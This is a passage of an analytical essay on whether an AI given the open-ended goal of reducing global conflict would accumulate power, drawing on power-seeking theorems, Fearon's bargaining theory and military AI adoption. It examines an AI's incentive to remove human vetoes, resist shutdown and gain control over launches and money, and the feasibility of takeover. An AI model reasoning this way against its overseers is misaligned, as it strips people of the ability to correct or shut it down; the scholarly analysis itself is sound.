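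For years the thesis rested on examples like this. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave it a mathematical form. The paper used a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent in a world with a finite number of states. At each step the agent chooses an action, which takes it to another state, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving each state a number. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the highest possible total reward.

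Power, in this model, is how well the agent could do from a given state, averaged over many goals that it might have:

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the best total reward the agent can earn starting from state *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent can't influence where it already is, and the fraction in front keeps the result on the scale of a single reward. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave then has a power of 1/2, because the agent can only get that state's reward, which averages 1/2. A state from which the agent can go directly to any of three states and stay there has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three random numbers.

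In a simple case, an agent reaches a fork in the road. The left branch leads to one outcome, and the right branch leads to a junction where the agent can choose among three others. If the values of the four outcomes are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best. An agent that seeks the best outcome will therefore go right three times in four, even if it places no value on having options. With nine outcomes on the right, it would go right nine times in ten.

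The argument also works without randomness. Suppose the four values are known to be 9, 5, 3 and 1. There are 24 ways to distribute them among the outcomes, and the 9 is on the left in six of these and on the right in eighteen. Turner and colleagues call the set of these rearrangements the *orbit* of a reward function, and they say that something holds for "most" reward functions when it holds for at least half of every orbit.

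The symmetry condition is that the larger branch, on the right, must contain a copy of the smaller one, on the left. This means the outcomes can be relabelled so that everything the agent can do on the left becomes something it can do on the right. Swapping the labels turns each arrangement of values that favours the left into a different one that favours the right, so at least as many arrangements favour the right as the left. A further theorem, for agents that maximise their long-run average reward, requires the symmetry only among the places where the agent can end up.

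The theorem applies to shutdown because, in the model, shutdown is a state the agent can never leave, so it gives one outcome and rules out all the others. In Pac-Man, dying at once leads to a single final screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of endings possible. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including many that have nothing to do with the game's score. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) later raised the bound for avoiding shutdown in a toy world from "at least half" to "at least three-quarters", which matches the figure in the fork example.

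Gaining power does not necessarily serve a goal. Turner and colleagues give an example in which going north leads to a power of 3/4 and going north-east to a power of 2/3, yet north-east is the better choice two times in three, because for most goals pursuing the extra power is a detour. A system told to reduce conflict could face the same choice if a civil war needed a mediator this month and a new satellite network would take five years to build.

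The theorem also assumes an agent that sees the whole state of its world and acts optimally, which no real system does. Clark describes a later extension by Krakovna and Kramár (2023) that loosens this by covering agents that learn some goal compatible with their training, though it still assumes that they learn a goal and reason from it. Turner and colleagues caution that their results don't prove that a superintelligence will seek power, and that designers usually try to choose a good reward function, so the agent's goal is not drawn at random. They add that they don't yet understand formally when seeking power means taking it from others.

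### Conflict is something other people do

An agent can have power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines a group ordering pizza whose members all like mushrooms and green peppers, but are so meek that they'd go along with any other suggestion. Each of them has absolute power over the toppings. When agents want different things and won't give way, an agent's power depends at least partly on whether it can stop the others.

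Even then, most goals give an agent only an indirect reason to weaken others. A paperclip maximiser needs steel, and it matters to the machine whether people can fight only if they might fight over the steel or the off switch. But conflict consists of what people do to each other. A war needs at least two sides that are able to fight, so a measure that leaves one of them unable to fight prevents that war, whether or not it brings the system any other benefit. Other people's power is part of the problem that the coalition asked the system to solve. (A system told to eradicate malaria would also have to reduce somebody's power, but only a mosquito's.)

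The veto over weapons launches in step 7 reduces conflict only by taking away leaders' ability to launch. We can see that this serves the goal without counting reward functions or imagining a machine with unknown desires. A critic could hold that most goals give no reason to disarm anyone and still agree that the goal of reducing conflict does.

This argument covers only the power to fight, though, and some of the other powers that people have prevent wars. Courts settle disputes that might otherwise turn violent, and voters can remove a reckless leader. Even armies sometimes keep the peace. If two neighbours deter each other, disarming one may invite the invasion that the system was meant to prevent. A competent system would take this into account. It might leave both armies alone, or it might conclude that disarming one country is worse than disarming none, but that disarming every country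 is best.

It is also hard to separate the power to fight neatly from other kinds of power. An opposition party that can fill a square with peaceful protesters might also be able to fill it with rioters. As with the free press, a system whose sole goal was to minimise deaths would tolerate the party only as far as it helped to prevent violence.

### Ten vetoes

Suppose that a peace plan works only if none of ten states blocks it, and each has an independent 5% chance of doing so. The chance that none does is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, which leaves a 40% chance that the plan is blocked even though each state is unlikely to block it. If all forty members of the coalition held vetoes, the chance that none used one would fall to about 13%. If no state could block the plan, the chance of it going unblocked would be 100%.

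| States that can still block the plan | Chance that none does | Gain from removing one more veto |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 3.2 points |
| 5 | 77% | 4.1 points |
| 2 | 90% | 4.8 points |
| 1 | 95% | 5.0 points |
| 0 | 100% | none left |

The plan gains more from removing each veto than from removing the one before. If nine states have already given up their vetoes, the argument for removing the tenth is stronger than it was for any of the first nine.

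But better terms could also improve the odds, with every veto still in place. If they reduced each state's chance of blocking the plan from 5% to 1%, the plan would go through about 90% of the time, which is three-quarters of the gain from removing the vetoes. These figures also assume that the states decide independently. If all ten always object for the same reasons, and so block together or not at all, the plan already has a 95% chance and removing the vetoes adds only five percentage points.

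Clark argues that any goal that takes time to achieve has a lower expected value if somebody may revoke it along the way, so a system with such a goal gains from anything that makes revocation less likely. Whether it gains most by complying, becoming indispensable, influencing people or removing their veto depends on the downsides of each. Clark also argues that giving the system a kinder goal does not solve this. A system that cares about human welfare has no reason to destroy people, but it can often find harmless ways to make them less likely to use a veto. In the scenario, only forty governments hold the veto, and whatever their members lose barely changes the total welfare of billions of people. In the limiting case Clark describes, the veto formally survives but nobody can ever exercise it, which is roughly the coalition's position after step 8.

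All this assumes that the system treats its goal as settled and sees no value in correction. Vetoes also block bad plans, and a system that allows for its own mistakes should count that in their favour. Suppose that one plan in ten would start a war, and that each of the ten states has a 50% chance of noticing and blocking such a plan. Only about one bad plan in a thousand then gets through, while good plans still succeed 60% of the time. If a good plan counts as a benefit of 1 and a bad plan as a loss of *L*, the average result is about 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 with the vetoes and 0.9 − 0.1*L* without them. The vetoes are therefore worth keeping if a bad plan does more than about 3.6 times as much harm as a good one does good. Where nuclear weapons are involved, it could easily do far more. So the incentive to remove vetoes is strongest in a system that is confident in its own judgement, and a run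 of successful forecasts could make both the system and its members more confident than they should be.

### How much the general thesis predicts

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests the general thesis by imagining a superintelligence, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In a single choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. This is consistent with the three-in-four result, because the fork involves four possible plans and three of them begin by going right. Gallow gets the same kind of result from a game in which Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. Sia will very probably wait on the first day, because only one plan takes the first prize.

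Gallow accepts that random desires favour choices that lead to more choices, but questions whether seizing power is usually such a choice. A world without people might offer fewer decisions, since other agents tend to force decisions on us. The bias also doesn't protect Sia's survival. If playing it safe ends the game, while each round of Russian roulette that Sia survives brings another choice, random desires favour playing Russian roulette. Finally, an option can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. Asked for a number up to a billion, Gallow would be more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to pick either.

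Clark replies that a goal that takes time gives a reason to avoid interruption whatever the distribution of goals looks like, but concedes that the direction of an incentive, without its size, is not a prediction. A simpler reply for the peace scenario is that the coalition chose the goal rather than drawing it at random, so one can ask directly what would serve it. Anyone who relies on this reply can't also cite Turner and colleagues' theorem as evidence about the peace system, because the theorem also depends on counting goals. The theorem becomes relevant again only if training produced some other goal that nobody can identify.

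Gallow also describes an agent whose only goal is to bring a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would be a mistake for this agent, because it would delay the milk. Turner and colleagues mention an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who imagined a machine that turns the planet into computers in order to prove the Riemann hypothesis. AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026 without doing this. Both tasks have an end, and an agent that can finish its task soon has little use for spending a long time gaining power. "Reduce global conflict" has no end, so power gained early can remain useful for as long as the system runs.

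Another problem, raised by Tarsney, is that two positions often can't be ranked by how much power they give. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes. In position A, it can rule out any one of them, and the other three are then equally likely. In position B, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, and the others get 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one prefers A, because it is certain to be satisfied there and has only a 5/6 chance in B. If it wants only one of the four, it prefers B, because its chance of getting that outcome is 1/2 there and 1/3 in A. Which position is more powerful depends on what the agent wants, so we can't predict which one an unknown agent would choose just from knowing that agents seek power.

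A system that aims at peace is probably closer to the agent that is easy to please, since countries can be at peace in many ways and the instruction doesn't specify which. If so, it would value the power to rule things out, such as through vetoes and monitoring, more than the power to bring about one particular future.

The ranking problem fades as power approaches the absolute, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. In Tarsney's framework, no rational agent ranks any position above that one, whatever its goals, and most would give up a lot or take considerable risks to reach it if they would otherwise have very little influence. The exceptions are agents that expect to do well anyway or would have to give up too much in the pursuit. Tarsney thinks the convergence thesis may predict rather little in a world with many strong actors, where nobody can hope for absolute power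 and reaching for it is dangerous. The system is in a world like that at step 2, when it advises mediators. By step 7 it has few rivals left, at least within the coalition, so Tarsney's argument applies much better to the later steps.

### Useful is not the same as pursued

Gallow observes that being a billionaire would help with many goals, yet most people don't try to become one. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, develops this into a wider criticism by separating the claim that power would help an agent from the claim that the agent will pursue it, and from the much stronger claim that the agent will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. Thorstad could use more money but would not rob a bank, even if it were safe, because other people's welfare, fairness and the law matter too. Anyone who argues that the usefulness of power would lead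 a machine to cause catastrophe therefore has to show that the machine would have no such scruples, or only very weak ones.

Thorstad doesn't think the theorem can show this. Suppose the designers replace shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. Dreamland offers more options than anything else in the model, so most reward functions favour going there. Either the danger has an absurdly easy solution, or we learn little about real agents by counting options. Thorstad adds that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Someone who helps an old woman across the street could instead have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her, but having many such options doesn't make any of these crimes likely.

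Both criticisms of the theorem are sound, but they barely affect the argument about peace. A system that aims to reduce the number of wars would stay out of Dreamland no matter how many rooms were there, because it couldn't prevent a war from any of them.

The question of scruples is harder to answer. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, by then far from the best model, to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This doesn't show what models do when they can act, but a superintelligence with similar scruples might well decline to take step 7. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly point out that countries seek power without obliterating all their competitors, perhaps because they give at least modest weight to the welfare of foreigners.

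Giving modest weight to other values, such as freedom, may not be enough here. In the earlier example of three policies, someone who valued a point of freedom at 100 deaths still had to choose total surveillance. The peace system also does not need to kill anyone, so an aversion to killing would not stop it. It would need a strong aversion to ruling people.

A better reply is to accept Thorstad's point that a system may not pursue power even if power would be useful for its goal. In one version of premise 2, governments offer the system authority without being asked, because they think this power would help it bring peace. The eight steps can rely on this version, so they don't require the system to seek power.

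### Trade instead of domination

*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) gives an economic reason to doubt that a powerful machine would simply take what it wanted. It describes a misaligned superintelligence that wants zinc, which people own, and gives no weight to their welfare. If governments can punish theft, the superintelligence buys the zinc. If it is too strong to punish but has rivals, it takes only a little from each person, because people can move to a rival's territory. If it has no rivals, it still has a reason not to take everything, because people who lose everything this year will produce very little next year. Economists call this an encompassing interest.

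Thompson states the last case as an inequality. Let *S* be what the machine gets by taking everything now, *s* what it gets in each later year from a ruined population, and *T* what it could collect every year as a moderate tax. A discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures its patience. It prefers to tax when

δ × (*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

With *S* = 100, *s* = 10 and *T* = 40, δ must be at least 2/3. A machine that expects to run for centuries should easily be that patient. Even a machine with only one chance to take anything might pay in advance, because people could refuse to produce more than they need to survive, which would leave no extra zinc to steal. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the machine, they can't leave, and the machine doesn't care about the future.

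The comparison with zinc is loose, because a peace system mainly needs people to refrain from fighting. But it still depends on them for honest reports, soldiers who respect a ceasefire and the taxes that pay for aid. If it treated people badly, it would lose all of these, and a resentful population would be more likely to revolt. Thompson's reasoning therefore gives some grounds to expect life under the system to be tolerable.

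It gives much less reason to expect that people would keep control. In Thompson's case without rivals, the ruler is a "rational autocrat" that taxes its subjects moderately because they have nowhere else to go. After step 8, the coalition's members can no longer easily punish their system or leave it. Their only remaining protection is the system's patience, which protects their prosperity but doesn't give them back any say.

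Trade could also be a better way than force to get peace. In the example of the ten vetoes, better terms raised the plan's chance of success to about 90%. Taking the vetoes by force would work better only if it had less than about a 10% chance of wrecking the plan, and forcing ten armed states to submit is surely riskier than that. The economic objection is therefore strong against a machine that seizes power, but weaker against one that receives power in a bargain, because a state that gives up its veto willingly has little reason to fight over it. Step 7 is such a bargain, and it leaves the system holding every veto.

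## Military systems: from forecasting wars to blocking launches

The launch veto in step 7 is a bargain among states that could otherwise keep threatening each other. Whether they would accept it, and why a system that aims at peace would offer it, depends on why states fight. War destroys lives and property, so two governments would both do better by agreeing beforehand to whatever a war would have decided. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) treats their failure to do so as the central puzzle about war.

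### Why states fight when they could settle

Suppose that states A and B both claim a province worth 100 to each of them. A war would cost each side 10, and A would win it 60% of the time. Fighting is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B, so both would do better with any split that gives A between 50 and 70. The width of that range, 20, equals the two sides' combined costs, so there are settlements both would prefer as long as war costs something. The lack of a world government doesn't by itself explain why states fight, because it doesn't prevent them from agreeing to one of these settlements.

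Fearon found three explanations that could hold for rational leaders. One is that each side knows things about its own strength and determination that the other doesn't, and has reasons to mislead. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. If the Russians' figure was 90%, then with the stakes and costs above, Russia would have refused anything less than 80 and Japan anything less than 40, a total of 120 when there was only 100 to divide. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how much their army had improved, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe them if they said so, and explaining how they planned to win would have made winning less likely.

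Another explanation is that states can't always commit to an agreement. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without "an effective sheriff", neither can rely on the other's promise. Repeated dealings don't help, because a gunslinger who trusts the wrong person once will be killed before the next deal.

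States are in the same position when attacking first brings a large advantage. Suppose A would win 75% of the time if it attacked first and only 45% if B did. Attacking first is then worth 65 to A and 45 to B. These add up to 110, so no division of the province gives both of them enough to keep them from attacking. Peace is stable only if the advantage of going first is smaller than the combined costs of war, and here the advantage is 30 (75 − 45) while the costs are 20. Fearon doubted that the advantage is often large enough to rule out every settlement. Even in July 1914, when European leaders had extreme ideas about the value of striking first, they didn't reason that somebody was bound to attack whatever the diplomats agreed. More plausibly, the advantage narrows the range of workable settlements and makes every other obstacle to agreement worse.

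The last explanation is that some stakes, such as a throne, are hard to divide. Fearon found this the least convincing, because states can compensate each other, take turns or draw lots. Powell (2006) argues that these cases are commitment problems too. Two claimants could toss a coin for a throne if each could trust the other to accept the result.

### The argument for a sheriff

Better information can help when two sides disagree about who would win. It does little for the gunslingers, who already know which deal they want but need somebody to make breaking it unattractive. In the example of the province, a force that took a further 15 from whoever attacked first would reduce the value of attacking to 50 for A and 30 for B, and the whole range of settlements would be possible again. A system with the goal of reducing war therefore has a reason to seek armed force, even if its own survival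 is not among its goals. People can believe a promise when an impartial force will enforce it, and the parties may well ask for that force themselves.

The force must be impartial, because one that serves a single side is worse than none. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

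The argument is much older than the theory of bargaining. Thomas Hobbes (1651) wrote that "Covenants, without the sword, are but words" in *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, a chapter of *Leviathan*. He proposed that people confer all their strength on one man or one assembly, each on condition that the others did the same. Step 7 contains almost the same condition. Hobbes also thought that a temporary authority would not be enough, because people who unite for one war fall out again when it is over. In *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of *Leviathan*, he argued that attaching conditions to the ruler's power is useless, because there is no judge to decide whether the ruler has broken them. He recommended this grant of power even though he saw that people could not take it back.

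Fearon's theory supports much less than this. In the example, a penalty of slightly more than 5 would be enough to make some settlement stable. If the two states thought that the force had only a one-in-four chance of acting, the penalty would have to be slightly more than 20. A small force that is certain to act can therefore deter as well as a larger one that might not, and the calculation does not require a monopoly of arms. Peace might not require such a force at all, since some settlements would hold without one if early warning cut the advantage of going first from 30 to 15. But a system with an open-ended goal has a reason to go further, because a wider range of stable settlements makes war even less likely.

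The theory also leaves out irrational leaders, and leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. Fearon set the second group aside but said that they matter a great deal in practice. A penalty that falls on the country might not deter a president who expects to escape it. Taking away the president's ability to launch would work better than threatening punishment, because it would prevent the attack.

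### From forecasts to air defence

At step 1 the system receives data and governments hear its forecasts, but it commands nobody. It could examine both armies' secrets and publish only the odds, which no government can do for itself. In 1904 the Russians might have learned from such a forecast that they were overconfident, without learning the Japanese plan. But governments would first have to show the system their war plans, and the more secrets they share, the more valuable even this mildest grant of power becomes. They also gradually stop making their own estimates, and a government can ignore the system's forecasts only if it still employs analysts who can do the work.

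A recent case shows what those analysts are for. In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military planned to intercept the ship, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had generated the report with a large language model, according to Biddle (2026) in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*. Officials discovered the error shortly before the planned boarding, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026).

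The model had no authority over any ship. People supplied the force because they believed the report, and other people caught the mistake in time. The system in the scenario would presumably make fewer such mistakes, but because forty governments would all rely on it, fewer people would be left to notice the mistakes it did make.

The ceasefire sensors in step 3 let everyone see a breach, which makes a promise to hold fire more credible. Human observers stop patrolling the line, and the parties stop using their own evidence in disputes. The coalition could reverse this fairly easily by sending observers back and buying satellite pictures elsewhere. But the monitoring system can only report violations, so someone else has to act on them, and the sanctions in step 4 take time to have an effect. After a few visible breaches go unstopped, it will seem sensible to give the system a way to stop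 them.

At step 6, the system first receives authority to fire, but only at incoming aircraft and missiles. If it can intercept a surprise attack, the attacker gains less by going first, which is what Fearon's condition for peace requires. The system has to be extremely accurate because real attacks are so rare. Suppose that the network picks up 100 ambiguous signals a year and that only one real attack occurs every twenty years. An operator, human or machine, who misjudges one signal in a thousand will still raise about two false alarms for every real attack. The coalition can probably tolerate false alarms that only launch an interceptor, unless the target is an airliner, but it can't tolerate ones that launch a retaliatory strike. Step 6 permits only interception, and much of its safety depends on keeping that limit.

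Human crews have only minutes to make air defence decisions, so they end up monitoring the AI system while it decides. Because the system is nearly always right, they get little practice at overruling it. To resume control of air defence, a government would need trained crews, as well as radars and communication links that work without the system. Putting these in place could take years, and the country would be less protected from air attack in the meantime.

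### The power to say no

Step 7 looks modest because it lets the system block launches but not order them. It probably brings the largest gain in security of the four. The veto prevents launches made in anger or by mistake, and it removes any hope of winning by surprise. In exchange, the members give up sole command of their own weapons.

Members of the coalition would also give up the final say over retaliation, because a system that can block any launch can block a counterstrike. A hostile government outside the coalition would then have to guess what the system would allow. If it guessed that the system would block a counterstrike to save lives, the members' weapons would no longer deter it. The system could prevent this by promising to permit retaliation, but it would then face a commitment problem. After an attack, blocking the counterstrike might save millions of people, so a system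 that minimises deaths would have a strong reason to break its promise.

Step 7 is difficult to undo, as the gunslingers illustrate. If one member recovers its launch authority while the other thirty-nine remain under the veto, it gains an enormous advantage from striking first. The others would take the attempt as preparation for an attack, and they might be right. The safe way to undo the step is for all forty to recover their weapons at the same moment while someone trustworthy checks that nobody goes early, and by then the system is the obvious candidate for that job.

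### What armed forces have delegated so far

By late 2026 the American armed forces relied heavily on AI for intelligence and planning, and much less for anything nuclear. In the campaign against Iran, US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude, through the Maven Smart System targeting platform, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) puts the resulting pace at more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and cites a later figure of 5,000 targets in a single day.

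A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. Twenty officers on duty at all times, sharing the targets equally, would have about 29 minutes for each target. At 5,000 a day, they would have less than six. Whether human approval is a real check therefore depends partly on how many officers there are, and a rule that only requires approval doesn't set that number. Witnesses told Congress in September that approval may not be enough to ensure control, because AI leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

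The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026 requires it to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release. The strategy also set up a board that can waive rules on testing, contracting and hiring unless they are in statute. In May, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude, the Pentagon raised the number of companies that may supply such models to its most secret networks from one to eight. This change happens to bring it closer to what Forethought recommends. A presidential memorandum in June named reliable and controllable AI as one of its four pillars but, as Kane and Chaudhry point out, assigned no office or money to it. They fear that officers will defer too readily to a machine that produces fluent recommendations with exact coordinates.

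Work on drones is moving more slowly. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, gives October 2027 as the target for a first working version. The new command needs approval from Congress, but the officials in charge wrote that if no legislation came, the secretary could delegate existing authorities "as necessary". The command would concentrate authority over the machines in a human commander, not an AI system, but anyone who later wanted to hand that authority to an AI system would have to persuade one organisation instead of many.

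The main American rule on autonomous weapons, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but officials have never clearly defined the phrase. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that tries to define it more precisely. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would require that operators be able to supervise the systems, intervene, shut them down and take manual control. The military would also have to record how the systems select targets, as well as any failures and near misses. The office that would test the systems faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

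The committee's draft would forbid the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would not forbid AI in nuclear targeting, though a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed that. Read literally, the ban on launch decisions wouldn't rule out step 7, because a system that can only block launches never initiates one. The requirement for manual control would be a bigger obstacle to step 7. Step 8 is hard to reconcile with any rule that operators must be able to shut a system down.

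In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) write that nuclear operations are for now "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's use of AI, though they mention progress in cybersecurity for the nuclear command network. In November 2024 China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, which Scharre and Depp call a valuable first step. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) describes human launch authority as a broad political principle that states still have to turn into working safeguards. The principle protects people best against an AI that launches weapons too readily. It protects them less well in the peace scenario, where an AI blocks launches, because a government could accept such a system while sincerely insisting that only humans can order a launch.

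### Why an army is hard to take over

Many accounts of AI takeover end with a machine that commands armed force. Steckler (2026) argues in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* that gaining this command is far harder than it sounds. An AI system would have to seize existing weapons, build its own, or persuade armies not to fight back.

An AI would have difficulty seizing existing weapons because people guard and operate them, and most have no connection to the internet. The United States has more than 2 million troops, about 750 bases abroad, thousands of aircraft and tanks, and millions of small arms. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for roughly $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and other equipment, and writes that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Most of the drones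 that the military calls "AI-enabled" have human pilots, and someone still has to switch on the small ones and load the larger ones onto a catapult.

The military would have to replace much of this equipment before it became vulnerable, and it replaces equipment slowly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about thirty years after machine guns had made mounted cavalry obsolete. The nuclear command system used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019. Steckler grants that a superintelligence might overcome any single obstacle but thinks it is unlikely to overcome all of them, especially since people would grow more alert to the danger while it tried.

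Offline equipment is less of an obstacle in the peace scenario, because governments connect their air defences to the system themselves. But the military is still unlikely to hand over enough control, whatever the pressure from rival countries, which is Steckler's first obstacle. Slow procurement also delays a willing government almost as much as it delays an intruder. If forty governments voted for step 6 tomorrow, they might spend twenty years refitting their air defences, with several elections and plenty of time to change their minds. If the handover took a ministry twenty years, regaining control would also take more than a year.

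The system would depend less on crews to block a launch than to attack, because it wouldn't need the thousands of people who load, fuel and aim an arsenal. Maintenance crews would still have some leverage over step 6, since they repair the radars and reload the interceptors, and the system's defences would decline if they stopped work. They would lose that leverage if machines took over the maintenance.

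Ordinary forces are a more serious problem for the scenario, because none of the eight steps gives the system command of tanks, helicopters or infantry. After step 8, a government that wanted the system gone could still send soldiers to the buildings where it runs. But those buildings are on some country's territory, and the other members agreed to step 8 so that no single government could do this. They might order their own soldiers to defend the system. The human crews that Steckler's objection relies on would then be protecting it, without the system having persuaded or threatened any of them. If most of the governments changed their minds together, their armies could probably still shut it down. The military steps alone therefore can't support premise 4, that people can't undo the sum of the steps. The premise also needs some reason why the governments would fail to act together.

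Steckler's examples of slow adoption mostly involve equipment, but the Iran campaign shows that analysis and planning software can spread much faster. A system that draws up the target list can influence a war even if every aircraft has a human pilot and no internet connection. This influence is weaker than command because officers can reject the list, but it arrives early and doesn't require the military to replace any equipment.

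### Rivals outside the coalition

Forty governments are about a fifth of the world's total, and the rest would have reason to worry about a machine that holds a veto over forty arsenals. States tend to arm and form alliances against any power that grows strong enough to threaten them, which international relations scholars call *balancing*. The political scientist Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states respond to threats more than to strength alone, so a powerful neighbour with peaceful intentions may provoke less resistance. But governments outside the coalition would have little way of checking what the system intends.

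Outside states might go further than arming and attack first. Suppose that an outside state would win a war against the coalition 40% of the time today, but only 10% of the time once the coalition has integrated its forces. With the same stakes and costs as before, fighting now is worth 30 to the outsider and fighting later is worth nothing. It will stay peaceful only if it can count on getting at least 30 permanently. The coalition might promise that much to avoid a war, but once it had grown stronger it would have a reason to break the promise. Fearon treats preventive war as a commitment problem of this kind, and quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. The common authority proposed in *Leviathan* doesn't help here, because an authority strong enough to keep peace among the coalition's members is still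 a powerful armed rival to everyone else. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to AI and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mainly because of commitment problems.

The coalition could reduce the danger. The veto makes its members less able to attack anyone, including outsiders. Because the instruction is to reduce *global* conflict, the system should also give deaths outside the coalition the same weight as deaths inside it. If outside governments could verify both points, they might have less to fear from the forty countries than before. They would probably want inspectors to have access to the system, and the members might reasonably worry about what else those inspectors would learn.

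Balancing counts mainly against premise 2, that power serves the goal. A competent system would foresee the reaction and might decline steps 6 and 7 because they would cause more wars than they prevented. It might also take them slowly, or offer the outsiders membership first. Of these options, bringing everyone in would clearly serve peace best if it worked, since no rival would be left to provoke. It would also leave no armed forces outside the system's veto.

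## Financial and communication systems: paying, punishing and informing

The governments could still shut the system down if they acted together, but they would need money and communication to do so. The coalition has good reasons to give the system authority over both, because controlling them can prevent wars without military force.

### Buying peace and finding a deal

In the example of the province worth 100, attacking first was worth 65 to state A and 45 to state B, so no division could satisfy them both. Suppose an outside fund pays each state 6 as long as neither attacks. If A gets 60 of the province and B gets 40, peace is worth 66 to A and 46 to B, and neither gains by attacking. Aid to a country that has just ended a civil war works roughly like this, as do pensions for rebels who hand in their weapons.

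A fine of 6 for attacking first would also be enough. The fund pays out 12 whenever it succeeds, but a fine that both sides believe in costs nothing because nobody has to collect it. A system with a limited budget would therefore prefer punishment wherever it could make the threat believable. Governments find that difficult because sanctions also hurt companies at home, which lobby against them. Their promises of aid are hard to believe too, since the next parliament can cancel them. Both would be more believable if something that never faces an election controlled the money, which is much of the case for step 4.

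Information helps with another of Fearon's causes of war, each side's incentive to mislead the other. Suppose that attacking first brings no advantage, so that A will accept any share from 50 upwards and B will accept any division that leaves A with 70 or less. If both tell a mediator the truth in confidence, it can propose the midpoint, 60. But A can raise the midpoint to 65 by claiming to need 60. If A claims to need 65 and B claims that it can't let A have more than 55, the mediator finds no overlap, and the two states may go to war even though both would have accepted any share for A between 50 and 70. A mediator could avoid this if it could check A's claims against A's arms purchases and B's claims against messages between B's generals. So even a mediator with no ambitions of its own has a use for bank records and private communications.

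Communication can also set off killing. During the Rwandan genocide of 1994, the radio station RTLM called on its listeners to kill Tutsi. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) compared villages that could receive the station with villages where hills blocked the signal, and estimated that the broadcasts accounted for about a tenth of the participation in the violence. That is a large number of deaths, which any critic of step 5 has to address.

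### From advice to authority

The VIEWS project, run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, already publishes monthly machine forecasts of battle deaths up to three years ahead. Such forecasts work best where people are already fighting, because recent violence is a strong predictor of more. The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh use "the hard problem" to mean predicting war in a country that has been at peace for years, where prevention would help most. They found that the topics newspapers cover give some warning. A superintelligence might do much better, but its forecasts would also affect the events they predicted. If it put a country's risk of civil war at 30 percent, lenders would charge the government more, and the government might have to cut the pay of the soldiers whose loyalty it most needed. To avoid this, someone would soon suggest that the system lend the government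 money itself.

Step 2 has a precedent in the "Habermas Machine", which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Small groups of people in Britain wrote down their views on political questions. One language model drafted statements for the group to endorse, a second predicted how each member would rank them, and the group received the draft with the best combined ranking. The members criticised it and received a revised version. They preferred the machine's statements to those of a human mediator 56 percent of the time, and agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points. *Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on 50 invented disputes, which were closer to real quarrels. Judges who didn't know which messages came from humans rated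 the models' messages to the parties as equal to or better than the human ones in 84 percent of cases.

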